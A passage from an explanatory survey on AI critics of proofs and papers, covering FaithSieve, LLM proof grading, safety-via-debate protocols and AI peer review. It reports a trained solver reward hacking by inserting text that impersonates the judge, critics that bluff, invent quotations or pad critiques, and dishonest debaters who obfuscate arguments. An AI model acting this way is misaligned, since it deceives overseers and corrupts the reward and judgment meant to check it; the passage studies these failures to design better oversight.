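5. If the translation is faithful enough, a prover tries to prove the claim, or to refute it if it looked wrong. A simple calculator handles purely numerical claims such as 3 + 4 = 7.
6. FaithSieve names the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs the remaining evidence and decides.

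The faithfulness score in the fourth stage is

*S* = √(*S*_prem × *S*_conc) × *S*_hol

where *S*_prem measures how well the translation preserves the premises, *S*_conc does the same for the conclusion, and *S*_hol is an overall rating. Suppose that a translation of step 3 adds the condition about shared factors and gets 0.5, 1 and 0.8. Its score is √0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.57. Because the parts are multiplied, a translation that changes the conclusion completely scores 0 however well it preserves the premises. Some mistakes, such as proving the converse, disqualify a translation whatever its score.

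FaithSieve labels each claim as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and it counts a failed proof attempt as inconclusive rather than as an error. It also records why a claim was inconclusive, which avoids the ambiguity of Sun's OPEN label. The labels could form part of a scope statement, although inferences outside the selected group receive no label.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory. They scored exact locations much as ProcessBench does. The table gives the share of proofs for which each version named the first wrong step or correctly found no error.

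| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the proof and answers | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small inferences, reviewed without Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| FaithSieve with a looser faithfulness check | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without small inferences | 60.9% | 62.3% |

The smaller model gained mostly from the splitting, and GPT-5.4 mostly from the formal checks. With a looser faithfulness check, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than when it only read the proof, so unfaithful Lean results were worse than having no Lean results. FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 scored 84.5 percent on 200 university-level proofs, compared with 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 alone. It got every linear algebra proof right but only 60 percent of those in convex analysis.

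### Grading whole proofs

Many systems still ask a model for a single grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and added errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points under a 0-to-7 marking scheme.

Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two human experts scored 0.76 against each other. No model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. Of the four models they examined more closely, three gave about 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average.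 None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current ones may grade better.

MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 by making the model defend specific grades. The model writes arguments for each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the arguments are. It returns most often to grades that look fair or that it has rarely examined. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, which a referee of a new theorem does not have.

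Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that verdicts of correct or incorrect depended heavily on the prompt. With a general prompt, one model accepted almost every proof, and only 18 percent of those it accepted were correct. With the prompt from Huang and Yang's verifier, 58 percent of the proofs it accepted were correct, and it still accepted 87 percent of all the correct proofs.

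Training the model to give the right verdict also seemed to help. With a third prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23 to 54 percent. Mahdavi and colleagues then tried the trained model on problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer hardly changed, from 60 to 63 percent, but the model accepted only 17 percent of the solutions with right answers, down from 67 percent. It had apparently become stricter without getting much better at recognising correct mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to notice stylistic signs such as missing justifications.

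They also showed how easily a blanket verdict can be right for bad reasons. On one widely used set of proofs, they marked a proof as correct only if it contained a row of three hyphens and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". This rule was right 65 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, because models often failed at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs used hyphens to separate sections. A critic that had to name a faulty step could not score well this way.

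Splitting a proof into steps did not solve the problem by itself. When Mahdavi and colleagues judged every step and accepted a proof only if all of them passed, they rejected many more correct proofs. If a critic independently raises a false alarm on 3 percent of sound steps, it will reject about 46 percent of sound 20-step proofs. Pseudo-Formalization's calibrator and FaithSieve's final stage both let a model dismiss such objections.

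Finally, they asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 proofs had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was therefore 85 percent, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Taking a majority of five judgments didn't help, and neither did supplying a correct solution.

### Two wrong verdicts on research proofs

ProofCouncil, the agent that worked on the Erdős problem, took part in the second batch of First Proof. One copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another acts as critic. The critic's memory carries over between rounds, but the system replaces the critic with a fresh copy every three rounds. A problem counts as solved only if a fresh critic accepts the proof. ProofCouncil submitted answers to nine of the ten problems, and referees judged six of them correct with at most minor revisions.

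On the eighth problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical assertion that neither it nor its cited references proved. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the submission to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it changed this to major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central assertion was unsupported. It may have just deferred to the referees. But its initial request for minor revisions shows that a critic can roughly locate a fault and still misjudge how much of the proof depends on it.

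On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, while the referees judged the result correct up to minor revisions. A critic and a referee could find the same small faults and still reach these two verdicts, because a rejection doesn't show whether the faults are easy to fix. A narrow objection would show the author whether the two disagreed about the mathematics or only about how serious the faults were.

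The tenth problem suggests that a critic can also become more lenient as a discussion goes on. The critic that remembered the discussion accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while new critics that had not seen the discussion rejected all seven.

Unsupported assertions like the one in the eighth problem may be common. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight relied on an important claim that the model had not justified, and none contained a citation that they could confirm was invented. One proof asserted the claim that the problem was designed to test and called it a "fundamental result".

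They built a tool that searches for such phrases and asks a model whether the claim needs a proof. All five of its confirmed objections were right, but it caught only four of the eight proofs. The others mostly applied real results where their conditions did not hold. To catch those, a critic has to look up the result and check each condition, as Barkallah and colleagues' prompt for the First Proof test requires.

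More recent systems still approve broken proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript on a conjecture Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify, the error-finding system of Nie and colleagues, found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

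Proof-writing has since improved quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil earned a pass on nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. A passing proof could still contain minor, easily corrected errors for a critic to find.

### How far mathematicians agree

All of these scores use mathematicians' judgments as the standard. The philosopher Jody Azzouni has argued that mathematicians are remarkably good at agreeing on whether a proof establishes a theorem. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) calls this somewhat exaggerated and agrees with Reuben Hersh, who wrote that mathematicians disagree, make mistakes and are sometimes unsure whether a proof is correct. The paper adds that agreement can be partly social, because a student may not press an objection against a senior colleague.

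Human graders were right about 90 percent of the time on the set of proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues beat with their rule about triangles. Mahdavi and colleagues considered those grades too noisy for testing the best models, one of which already scored 88 percent. Ospanov and colleagues' two experts gave the same grade to only 58 percent of solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85 percent. A model that matched one expert's exact grade 58 percent of the time would therefore agree with that expert as often as the other expert did.

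These figures do not show whether the experts disagreed about where the errors were or about how many points to deduct for them. Two graders might object to the same lemma, but one might deduct one point and the other three. The distinction matters for training a critic to make narrow objections, because the location of an error could be a reliable label even where the grade is not.

Researchers often remove contested proofs from their tests. For their First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues kept a proof only if every referee considered it essentially flawless or every referee asked for major revisions. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it excludes proofs that needed only minor revisions, like ProofCouncil's answer to the third problem, and proofs that divided the referees. On such proofs, a critic most needs to say exactly what is wrong and how much follows from it.

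## Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim

A critic asked for a narrow objection may still give a vague one, whereas debate makes narrowness part of the rules. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue about an answer in short statements, while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive debate, each round takes up one part of the previous round's claim, and the judge rules only on the small claim left at the end.

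### How ten rounds cover 1,024 steps

Suppose a model, the prover, has added up 1,024 receipts and claims that they come to $50,000. The true total is $49,100, because the prover read one receipt for $100 as $1,000. A second model, the opponent, has gone through the receipts too. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim in two. It says that the first 512 receipts come to $24,000 and the other 512 to $26,000.
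2. The opponent disputes one of these subclaims, in this case the second.
3. The prover splits the disputed subclaim into two groups of 256 receipts, the opponent disputes one group, and so on.
4. After ten rounds, one receipt remains. The prover says it is for $1,000, and the judge looks at it.

The judge has checked ten additions of two numbers and read one receipt. The prover cannot hide an error by splitting its claim cleverly, because if a total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be wrong.

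Arguments that are not sums can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the programmer defends it by tracing the function's steps. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

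### What the opponent concedes

When the opponent disputes the second half of the receipts, it can no longer dispute the first. By the end it has let 1,023 receipts pass. This is harmless even if one of them is also wrong, since one wrong receipt is enough to show that the total is wrong. But the concession means only that the opponent expects to win without disputing those receipts, so nobody should read it as a scope statement saying that the opponent checked and accepted them.

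If the opponent disputes the wrong half, it concedes the half that contains the error. The debate then ends on a receipt that the prover read correctly, the judge upholds that reading, and the false total stands. A win for the prover is therefore good evidence for its answer only if the opponent could tell, in every round, which subclaim was false.

The fault may also lie in how the subclaims fit together. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran in 2019, in which people played the two models and argued about physics puzzles. Some dishonest debaters divided a puzzle in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. An honest opponent who had to dispute one of these claims would lose. *Debate update*, a later report by Barnes and Christiano, solved this by also letting the opponent dispute whether the claims together support the answer.

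The 2019 debates also showed why the rules had to make debaters choose which point to dispute. In a free-form debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues adopted, a debater must either concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round focuses on one challenged objection. Debaters could still shift the meaning of a vague claim, so the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was examined later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

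Under these rules, if debaters cede every objection, the judge should assume that each one was probably valid and that no obvious objection to the remaining claims was left out. Readers of an ordinary review are not told to assume either.

### Judging a step without seeing the rest

Recursive debate assumes that a judge can rule on the last claim without studying the whole argument. In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested a similar assumption with people. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

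With the most favourable settings for combining the estimates, arguments passed for 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59 and 55 percent. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

The rebutting expert could use only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges did not notice that the claim was unsupported. The trial is too small and too old to show how well current models judge single steps, but its rebuttal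 format would be a poor choice for any critic that has to object that a claim lacks evidence.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Now suppose the opponent has never seen the receipts and has only a bank statement, which shows that $49,100 left the account. The opponent knows the prover's total is wrong but not which half contains the mistake. If it guesses in every round, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the misread receipt, and otherwise the prover wins.

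An opponent could solve this problem by reading the receipts, but some arguments are too long or difficult to check that way. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could build such arguments on purpose. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number whose factors are hard to find. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest prover claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that no prime factor is smaller than some number *X* and that none is larger. At least one subclaim is false, but if an opponent always knew which, it could use this knowledge to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the opponent could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They had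 more trouble with physics arguments, where the dishonest versions looked much like honest ones.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the prover picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The second claim is false if *A* is true, and the first is false otherwise. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but an opponent that does not know whether *A* is true cannot tell which. The prover can split each claim again by a similar method. After ten rounds, one of its 1,024 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

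The best honest reply to a long, flawed argument is that every claim in it has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of such correct arguments for their physics problems and found that judges would often have needed at least 99 percent confidence in the final claims to reach the right verdict. They thought this was probably too much to expect of judges.

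Under the 2019 rules, a flaw counted only if the opponent could locate it. A dishonest prover could therefore exploit the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it, which Saunders and colleagues measured in ordinary critiques.

### Assigning probabilities to the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It becomes an estimator, whose only task is to say how likely each claim is to be true:

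1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that depends on how far this estimate agrees with its answer.
2. The prover splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
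4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains when it predicted the direction of the change and loses when it predicted the opposite.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose that a debate has reached its last round and the prover has made ten subclaims. One is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the subclaim turns out to be true, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

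0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover does no better by saying that 0.9 is too high. But if the prover knows that all ten subclaims are true, it gains 0.1 every time.

#### Why the argument has to be stable

A gain of 0.1 may be a small penalty for a large error. If the answer is right only when all ten subclaims are, the estimator can assume that exactly one of them is false. It then gives the whole answer a probability of zero while being off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusions are less sensitive to small errors in their parts.

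Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how sensitive an argument's conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. The claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. This is because overturning the majority requires errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones.

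#### The guarantee

Let *d* be the depth of the debate. An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

no matter how much computation the estimator uses. And for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. If η is small enough, a prover that is right half the time can expect only about half of what an honest one is sure of, so training for a higher payoff should favour correct answers.

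The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The prover must know the answer to every subclaim in its argument and find at least one stable way of splitting it. The human must judge the final claims correctly. The number of subclaims per round, *q*, must be small, because the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q*). Going from two subclaims to five multiplies that factor by 512. The limit on a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. Training must also reach a state where the estimator responds well to the prover's strategy, and the theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training will find it.

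If only stability is missing, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the protocol will also reject true ones. Its mistakes are false alarms rather than approvals of flawed steps. This would affect many mathematical proofs, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

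Their own work needed this kind of correction. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the error and changed the definition, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired theorem.

### Objecting to the structure of an argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates ρ for that argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

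In the example where the prover says two-thirds of papers support a claim, the opponent picks one of those papers. If the overall claim is false, the prover must have misdescribed at least a quarter of them, so the opponent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would reverse the majority. Here ρ = 50, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile to trust.

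Like Pollock's undercutting defeaters, this objection takes away the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. It also names no false step. Anyone can check the objection by counting the papers. But the prover loses the debate even if its claim is true and all 50 papers are sound.

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. One run has at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching a false answer, where *d* is the number of rounds. For example, suppose that a conclusion rests on a majority of 99 papers and each paper on a majority of 99 findings, with about two-thirds in favour at both levels. Although there are 9,801 findings, one run has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing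 a false conclusion, and 47 independent runs have at least a 95 percent chance.

The protocol helps much less with arguments in which every step is necessary. Halving such an argument gives ρ = 2 in each round, so ten rounds have a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single flaw among 1,024 steps. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Any such protocol needs roughly ρ^*d* questions, which in this case is as many as there are steps. The earlier debate about receipts appears to need only one question because its opponent had already read all 1,024 receipts.

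### Testing debate with a weaker judge

The two main experiments of 2026 used simpler debates, in which a critic objected to an answer and a judge decided whether the answer was correct, without splitting it into subclaims. They tested whether an objection helps a weaker judge, but not whether repeated narrowing would help more.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which a proposer solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and both could then reply. Many earlier experiments had instead assigned each debater a side, which forced some debaters to defend claims they would have rejected. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver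 has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

The score was macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate changed the score and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
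|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted a share of wrong answers that was 7 to 10 points lower and rejected about the same share of right answers. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in the consultancy condition.

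The useful critiques gave the judge something to test. For code, this was an input on which the program would fail, a witness in the sense used earlier. For the puzzles, the critic proposed a different rule or pointed to an inconsistency in the new grid. Suppose the proposer's rule moves every blue square one column to the right, but its answer leaves one blue square where it was. The judge can confirm the inconsistency by checking that one square. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so objections of this kind could help it a lot.

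In the two pairings where debate failed, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. But the critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so careful checking might not have helped much. Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations. Checking also went wrong in some of the Qwen debates, where the proposer and the critic both said that a solution was correct and the judge overruled them with a counterexample that contained arithmetic errors.

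A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend judging finished answers with one independent critique and no replies, which saves computation.

### Training the critic and the solver together

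*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies what happens when debate supplies the reward during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model judges another model's answers, and the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. In reward hacking, the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers.

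A Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on contest-style mathematics problems, playing both the solver and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison run, the judge saw only the solution.

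Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions did this. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

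#### What the critics learned

The critic's objections were less encouraging than the solver's accuracy. Some correctly pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. This is because the critic earns nothing for persuading the judge to accept a solution. A critic trained this way has a reason to leave the steps it accepts out of a scope statement.

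The reward also depended only on the final answer. In the proof that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6, a critic that correctly objected to step 3 would have lost if the judge had followed its instructions, because the conclusion is true. The critic could win honestly only when an error had made the answer wrong, so this training gives little reward for finding a false step when the conclusion is still true.

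In early runs without a word limit, the critic also wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit left less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their judges assessed finished answers from models that were not being trained to win. A reply may be worth adding when the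 critic has learned to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice.

In a last experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, which removed the penalty for conceding. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn which explanations worked.

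## Criticisms of scientific papers

Unlike a contest problem, a scientific paper usually has no answer key against which to check a judge's verdict. Other scientists judge it before publication, so the natural standard for an AI reviewer is how well they find errors.

### What human reviewers find

*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes a test the medical journal BMJ ran on its own reviewers. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

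Schroter and colleagues then tested training in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They randomly assigned about 600 reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent each reviewer three papers during the trial, each with nine major errors. On the first paper after training, the trained groups found about three errors and the untrained group about two. In a further analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.6 errors on the first paper, 2.7 on the second and 3.0 on the third.

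The 2008 analysis also found that reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed more errors than the others. More than 60 percent of them mentioned that the study had assigned its patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers. One such flaw can justify rejection, so a reviewer who found three of nine errors may still have given the right verdict. But the author would have learned about only a third of the problems, and might have taken the silence about the rest as approval.

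AI can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system looked for comments that were vague, unprofessional or apparently based on a misunderstanding, and privately suggested changes to the reviewer. If a reviewer wrote only that a method was not novel, for instance, the system could ask which earlier work they had in mind. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and 27 percent of those who received feedback revised their reviews. The trial shows that many reviewers will make a comment more specific when asked, but a more specific objection can still be mistaken.

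### Rating criticisms one at a time

Many studies have tested whether AI reviewers recommend the same decisions as human reviewers. This is a weak test, because human decisions vary so much. In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had scientists judge individual criticisms instead. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which both the original manuscript and the journal's reviews were public. AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts and could open the supplementary files, read and run code, and search the web. Forty-five scientists in related fields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960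 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, rated 2 for significance and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages over papers.

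| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller leads of the other two models could be. All three models made incorrect or unclear criticisms more often than the top-rated human. The rate was 13.8 percent for GPT-5.2 and 7.7 percent for the human.

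#### The limit of five criticisms

The fully positive rate is a form of precision, and it depends on how many criticisms a reviewer makes. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2 per paper with a limit of five, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8 with no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the AI, but it also required the AI to leave out its weaker points. A human reviewer who lists three typos after five serious problems gets a lower rate than one who lists only the five problems, even though the longer review is at least as useful.

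A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, but the top-rated human reviews contained about twice as many good ones. Over all the papers, scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to the humans' criticisms and 259 to GPT-5.2's.

A follow-up test suggests that AI reviewers could have made more criticisms without becoming less precise. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from 78 of the papers. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms per paper to fifteen, it made an average of 7.4 instead of 3.6. Its recall, the share of good human criticisms that it also made, rose from 27 to 42 percent, and its precision stayed at about 95 percent.

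However, an AI judge decided which criticisms in this test were good, and it seems to have been lenient. It put GPT-5.2's precision at 88.9 percent, although the scientists rated only 60.0 percent of that model's criticisms fully positive. A developer who used such a judge to reward a reviewer would train it to meet a much lower standard than the scientists'.

The scientists' ratings are also more reliable when averaged than as labels for single criticisms. Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed on correctness 85.8 percent of the time. But because each considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. They agreed on significance only 59.9 percent of the time.

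#### The same passage, a different objection

Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same criticism. They divided each criticism into a target, the criticism itself and the evidence, which correspond to the target, charge and witness of a narrow objection. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to tell apart, they share a target but make different criticisms.

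For 83.0 percent of the human criticisms, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper, but at least one made the same criticism for only 46.3 percent. Code reviewers showed a similar gap when they commented on the faulty file but missed the bug. In a paper, though, a different criticism may still be valid, because the same figure can have several faults.

A single AI reviewer repeated 27.1 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as a second human did (25.8 percent). About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 81.8 percent of these correct, so an AI reviewer can add correct criticisms to those of a human panel. A second AI reviewer adds less, because the AI reviewers repeated one another far more often than the humans did.

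#### Correct but overstated

The scientists also described a weakness of the AI reviews in 260 comments. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

In one example, GPT-5.2 objected that a paper on an experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep this information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The objection was specific, accurate and supported by quotations, but it treated a normal omission as a serious defect.

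This complaint is consistent with the AI reviewers' higher significance scores, because those scores measure how much an issue matters, not whether the reviewer exaggerated it. For example, a human who accurately reports a typo gets a low significance score without misleading anyone.

People who received AI reviews at a conference noticed the same tendency. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human ones. Authors and committee members rated statements about both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, but also agreed more strongly, by 0.38 points, that the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong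 opinions may have been more likely to respond.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce such exaggeration in an AI reviewer they released for authors to use before submission. When rating a problem's severity, the reviewer considers the limitations already stated in the manuscript. Authors can also challenge a criticism, and the AI must then defend it or concede. The benchmark scores do not show how much either feature helps.

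### Planting errors in papers

Expert ratings show whether a criticism is right, but they cannot reveal a fault that every reviewer missed. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting known ones in papers, as is done with bugs in code. Four recent benchmarks test AI reviewers this way.

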